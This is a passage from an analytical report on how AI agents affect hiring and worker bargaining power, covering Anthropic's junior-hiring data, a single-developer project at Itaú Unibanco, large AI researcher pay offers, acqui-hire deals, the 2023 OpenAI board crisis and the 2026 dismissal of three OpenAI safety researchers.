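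Staff who had been at Anthropic for at least a year were also 50% more likely to change departments in a given month in 2026 than in 2025. One team of writers automated its work on short texts, such as the greetings on Claude's website, and moved on to writing instructions and tests for Claude. If people can move so easily, a department that loses a specialist may be able to find a replacement elsewhere in the company. Generalists with good judgement could become more valuable and still be easier to replace than the specialists they work alongside.

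Hochstein concludes that agents can now do the well-defined tasks that firms used to give juniors, but that Anthropic doesn't yet trust the agents with a senior engineer's decisions. He wonders how the company will test judgement in interviews, which usually involve coding and system design.

### Objections to the Anthropic study

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) reports what researchers critical of Anthropic's study told the Guardian. Julián Posada, a social scientist at Yale, said the study came from "a company that wants to sell shares" and lacked an independent assessment. Anthropic was preparing to list on the stock market, and investors might pay more for a company whose product seemed able to replace staff. Anthropic published only totals and charts, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis.

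Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called it shortsighted to give work to AI while hiring fewer beginners. Morgan Frank of Case Western Reserve University said that in the wider labour market, conditions in jobs exposed to AI had begun to worsen before ChatGPT's release. Frank also mentioned "AI-washing", in which managers credit AI for cuts they would have made anyway. AI-washing can't explain much at a company that was tripling in size, but it could affect how managers answered the survey, since staff at an AI company have reason to sound enthusiastic about AI.

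Anthropic is also an unusual employer. Its staff can use new models early and know how they work, and its experienced applicants may include people whom few other firms could attract. Peter McCrory, who co-wrote the study, wrote in July 2026 that he saw no significant effect of AI on the American labour market, according to Fortune (2026). For Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), he and two colleagues interviewed people at 58 companies and heard of reduced hiring but few layoffs. That makes Anthropic's direction look less unusual, though all 58 companies were Claude customers.

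The data from Wilmers and colleagues show a company that needs thousands of people and has become less willing to train beginners. This differs from a future they mention, in which the founders of one-person start-ups direct swarms of agents and earn billions. They say that none of Anthropic's measures for its staff, such as shares and help with moving to new roles, directly addresses the fall in junior hiring.

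### One developer in place of four

A case from a Brazilian bank comes closer to the one-person firm. *One Developer Is All You Need* (Vilas Boas, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) describes a project at Itaú Unibanco, which has over 100 million clients. The bank wanted a system that would let people without an account sign documents electronically. It had planned for four engineers to build it in 18 weeks. Instead, one engineer built it with AI agents in nine weeks, in August and September 2025.

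The engineer used one agent to turn the bank's needs into a list of features and another to write detailed specifications. A third wrote the parts that depended on the bank's own rules, and the engineer checked its code against the specification. A fourth worked alone on standard parts such as message queues. The engineer accepted 90% of the agents' code without structural changes. Testers found one fault before release, and users found none afterwards.

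The engineer saved time mostly on coordination. In an ordinary team, a question for a security or design specialist might wait days for a meeting, but the engineer could get an answer from an agent in minutes. An accessibility specialist still had to approve each feature, and human reviewers still tested it before release. Each piece of work took 15 to 20 days from start to finish throughout the project, because faster coding didn't shorten the wait for those approvals.

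Some of the headline figures are weaker than they look. The engineer finished in half the time planned, which was six periods. But according to the same paper, the usual team of four delivered four or five features in four periods, so it would have needed four or five periods for these five features. By that measure, the engineer saved between a quarter and two fifths of the time. The paper also reports that the effort per unit of complexity fell from 8.93 hours to 2.2 and calls this a 51% reduction, but it would be 75%. Elsewhere it gives 2.2 as the number of units completed per hour. Even so, one person did in three periods what would have taken four people at least four periods, which is more than five times as much output per engineer.

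The staffing cost fell from R$492,000 to R$60,000, plus at most R$7,000 for the AI tools. In the plan, each of the four engineers cost about R$6,800 a week, and the one engineer who replaced them cost about R$6,700. On these figures, the bank kept the entire saving. The budget may use standard rates rather than actual pay, and nine weeks is too short for a pay review, but there is no evidence here that the engineer could demand higher pay.

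The engineer was nevertheless hard to replace while the project lasted. They had learned how the bank's older systems behaved over four years there, and the most common cause of rework was undocumented behaviour that the specification had left out. Vilas Boas and colleagues describe the arrangement as a single point of failure. They also found that few engineers at the bank had the necessary range of skills.

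The same method also makes the engineer easier to replace. To get good code from the agents, the engineer had to write down decisions that would normally have stayed in people's heads, and another engineer could have used those documents to take over. Vilas Boas and colleagues now think two engineers would work better than one, with occasional help from a product specialist, although they haven't tested this. If two engineers each cost as much per week as the one did and took just as long, the bank would still save about three quarters of the planned cost. Protecting against the loss of a key person would therefore be cheap, which leaves that person with little bargaining power.

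A single success can show that something is possible but not how often it would work, since teams that tried the same thing and failed are less likely to write papers about it. The engineer also collected the data, the project had clear requirements, and the bank had already settled how such systems should be built. Vilas Boas and colleagues would still want more people where requirements are disputed, or where someone must be on call for years. The agents have improved since 2025, so the same engineer could probably do more now, but an engineer who knew less about the bank might also manage.

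### What AI companies offered researchers

The largest known pay offers have gone to people who build AI models. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that Meta had offered members of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The Verge reported that Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told employees Altman was being dishonest. Bosworth said only a few people in senior roles had received offers of that size, and that the money was not simply a signing bonus. Lucas Beyer, one of three researchers who moved from OpenAI's Zurich office to Meta that month, wrote that the story of their $100 million bonuses was "fake news".

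According to the New York Times, Meta offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, about $125 million over four years, and doubled the offer after he declined. The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta offered Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, a package that could have reached $1.5 billion over at least six years if Meta's shares did extremely well. A Meta spokesman called that description "inaccurate and ridiculous". Tulloch declined the offer but joined Meta in October 2025.

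Meta has confirmed that it made a few very large offers, but it has not confirmed these amounts. Its spokesman acknowledged "one sizable offer" at Thinking Machines but disputed the details. In July 2025 its finance chief told investors that pay, particularly for technical recruits, would be the second-largest cause of rising costs in 2026, after infrastructure. Altman had an interest in making Meta look desperate, and Meta had an interest in making its offers look reasonable. Anyone negotiating with Meta or OpenAI stood to gain if the going rate looked high.

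An offer's value depends on its form as well as its size. A package worth $250 million over four years may consist mostly of shares that vest in stages. If it also depends on performance targets, it could be worth far less on the day of signing than the headline amount.

OpenAI responded by raising pay for people who stayed. The Verge reported in August 2025 that about 1,000 OpenAI researchers and engineers would receive special bonuses, from hundreds of thousands of dollars to several million. The number of people included suggests that OpenAI was worried about losing many of its staff, not just a few stars. Small German firms also raised pay for their remaining workers when a colleague died, though on a far smaller scale.

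Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a podcast interview that summer that the company would not match Meta's offers to individual employees. He thought it unfair to pay someone ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague because Mark Zuckerberg happened to have picked them. An employer has a financial interest in making this argument. But if Amodei is right that equally skilled colleagues exist, some people received enormous offers because a rival knew their names, and they were less irreplaceable than their pay suggests.

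### Hiring the leaders without buying the company

AI companies have also hired the leaders of start-ups and paid the start-ups for a licence or a stake, without taking over the rest of the business. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two founders of Inflection and most of its staff. Britain's competition authority classed this as a merger because the team and its know-how made up a large part of Inflection, but it allowed the deal. That August, Google rehired the founders of Character.AI and licensed its technology, reportedly for about $2.7 billion. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI, for about $14.3 billion, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work. In January 2026 Wired reported that Google DeepMind had hired the chief executive and about seven engineers from Hume AI, a voice software company, under a licensing agreement.

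These sums paid for more than the people hired. Meta received shares in Scale that it could in principle sell, and the licence fees also compensated investors who would otherwise have objected to losing the team.

Google's deal with Windsurf, which made a coding tool, shows how the money can be divided. In July 2025 Google confirmed that it had hired Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, along with a co-founder and some of the research staff, and had licensed the company's technology. The reported price was $2.4 billion. TechCrunch, citing unnamed sources, reported that half went to investors and half to pay packages for about 40 people, with a large part for the two founders. The packages would average $30 million each. If the founders got half of that $1.2 billion, the other 38 people would average about $16 million.

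Three days later another start-up, Cognition, agreed to buy what was left, including the product, the brand and the remaining staff. It said Windsurf had annual revenue of $82 million and more than 350 business customers. The business still had value without its leaders. But the employees Google left behind had spent a weekend not knowing whether their shares would be worth anything, although they had helped to build the product. In such a deal, what people receive depends on whether the buyer wants them personally, which may have little to do with how much they contributed to the company's success.

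### Ability, secrets or computing power

A researcher's pay might reflect rare ability, knowledge of how a rival trains its models, or how much computing power the researcher directs. Zuckerberg has stressed the last. In a July 2025 interview with The Information, he argued that a company planning to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing should do whatever it takes to hire the best 50 to 70 researchers. He said recruits wanted the fewest people reporting to them and the most chips.

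Suppose a researcher decides how to use $2 billion worth of computing a year and makes it 5% more productive, which is worth $100 million. If the next best candidate would make it 3% more productive, the first researcher is worth $40 million a year more to the company. At a start-up with $20 million of computing a year, the same difference in ability is worth $400,000. A pay package of $250 million over four years comes to $62.5 million a year, less than 0.1% of the $66 billion or more that Meta then expected to invest in 2025.

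This is the superstar effect with computing power in place of customers, so part of a researcher's value belongs to whoever owns the chips. The same person would be worth much less to a company that couldn't afford the chips. Only about five to ten companies can make such offers, so a researcher's bargaining power depends heavily on those companies continuing to compete for staff.

Knowledge of a rival's methods, by contrast, would be worth most in the first few months after a move, before the field changed. A second hire from the same team would add less than the first, since both would know many of the same things. Trade secret law forbids employees to take confidential documents with them, but a researcher will still remember which experiments failed. California doesn't enforce non-competes, so that researcher can start work at a competitor straight away.

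This explanation doesn't fit Deitke's case well. Meta can't have been paying mainly for a leading competitor's secrets, because he had worked at the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its models and methods, and had then helped to found a small start-up. The explanation doesn't fully fit the three researchers from Zurich either. They had moved together from Google DeepMind to OpenAI only months earlier, which suggests that they were valuable partly as a team, like the inventors whose output fell after they lost a partner.

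A better test would follow the same researchers through several job changes. If their pay reflects ability, it should stay high at any company with similar computing power. If it reflects knowledge of company secrets, it should fall as that knowledge ages. If it reflects computing power, it should change with each new employer's computing budget. Too few pay terms are public for anyone to run this test. The three causes also reinforce one another, because companies give the biggest computing budgets to the people they believe are most able.

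Even the best-paid researchers may lose their advantage. If models choose experiments more efficiently than experts do, as TasteVal found, a company may eventually need fewer people to direct its computing. A researcher who expects that has good reason to accept a four-year package now.

### When almost everyone at OpenAI threatened to leave

Pay offers reflect what a rival hopes a person will be worth, whereas a threat to leave shows what the present employer fears to lose. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. By 20 November, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to resign unless the board reinstated him and stepped down. The signatories said the board's conduct had shown that it couldn't oversee the company. Within five days of his dismissal, Altman had agreed to return under a largely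 new board.

The employees had an unusually good outside option. Microsoft had announced that it would hire Altman to lead a new research team, and it publicly promised jobs at matching pay to any OpenAI employees who wanted to follow him. They also had money at stake in OpenAI, which had been arranging for them to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Those shares would have been worth much less if the company had collapsed.

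Most of the people who signed were individually replaceable. Suppose a company makes $100 million a year with 700 employees, and losing any one of them would cost it $50,000 because colleagues could cover most of the work. 700 such losses add up to $35 million. But if all 700 leave together, nobody is left to cover the work and the company loses the full $100 million. Acting together gave the employees power that few of them had alone, as theory predicts for workers who can stand in for one another.

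Altman was hard to replace because hundreds of other employees might leave too, and Microsoft had offered them jobs. The board was able to find people to do his job, and filled the post of chief executive twice in three days, though the episode is sometimes told as proof that Altman himself was irreplaceable. It is unknown how many employees would have left. Some may have signed out of loyalty or because everyone around them was signing.

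The two sides never fully agreed on the reasons for the dismissal. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted for it, said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly withheld information from the board. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for the new board concluded that trust had broken down, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The old board had the legal power to dismiss him, but the firm found that it had not expected its decision to destabilise the company.

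### When OpenAI dismissed three researchers

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, an Associated Press report from that month, gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

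The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside organisation that tests AI systems. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. The public accounts don't settle which side is right.

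Whatever the reason, OpenAI expected to lose less by dismissing them than by keeping them. The board made the same judgement about Altman in 2023 and was wrong. Even if OpenAI was right this time, their work may have been hard to replace. An employer that believes someone has broken its trust may accept a large loss of expertise, just as a bank would dismiss a brilliant trader for breaking its rules.

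The cost to the company of losing a safety researcher may also be a poor measure of what that person contributes. If a researcher finds a danger in a model before its release, much of the benefit goes to the public, while the company may face a delay. Such a person could be very hard to replace from the public's point of view and still have little bargaining power with an employer that cares mainly about revenue. An engineer who makes training 5% cheaper has much more bargaining power, because the company receives the whole saving.

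The disputes differed in too many ways for a clean comparison. One was about who should run the company, and the other was about how three people had handled information. But the 2023 threat worked because almost the entire staff made it together and had guaranteed jobs elsewhere. The three researchers could not stop the company's work by leaving, and their uncommon skills alone did not protect their jobs.
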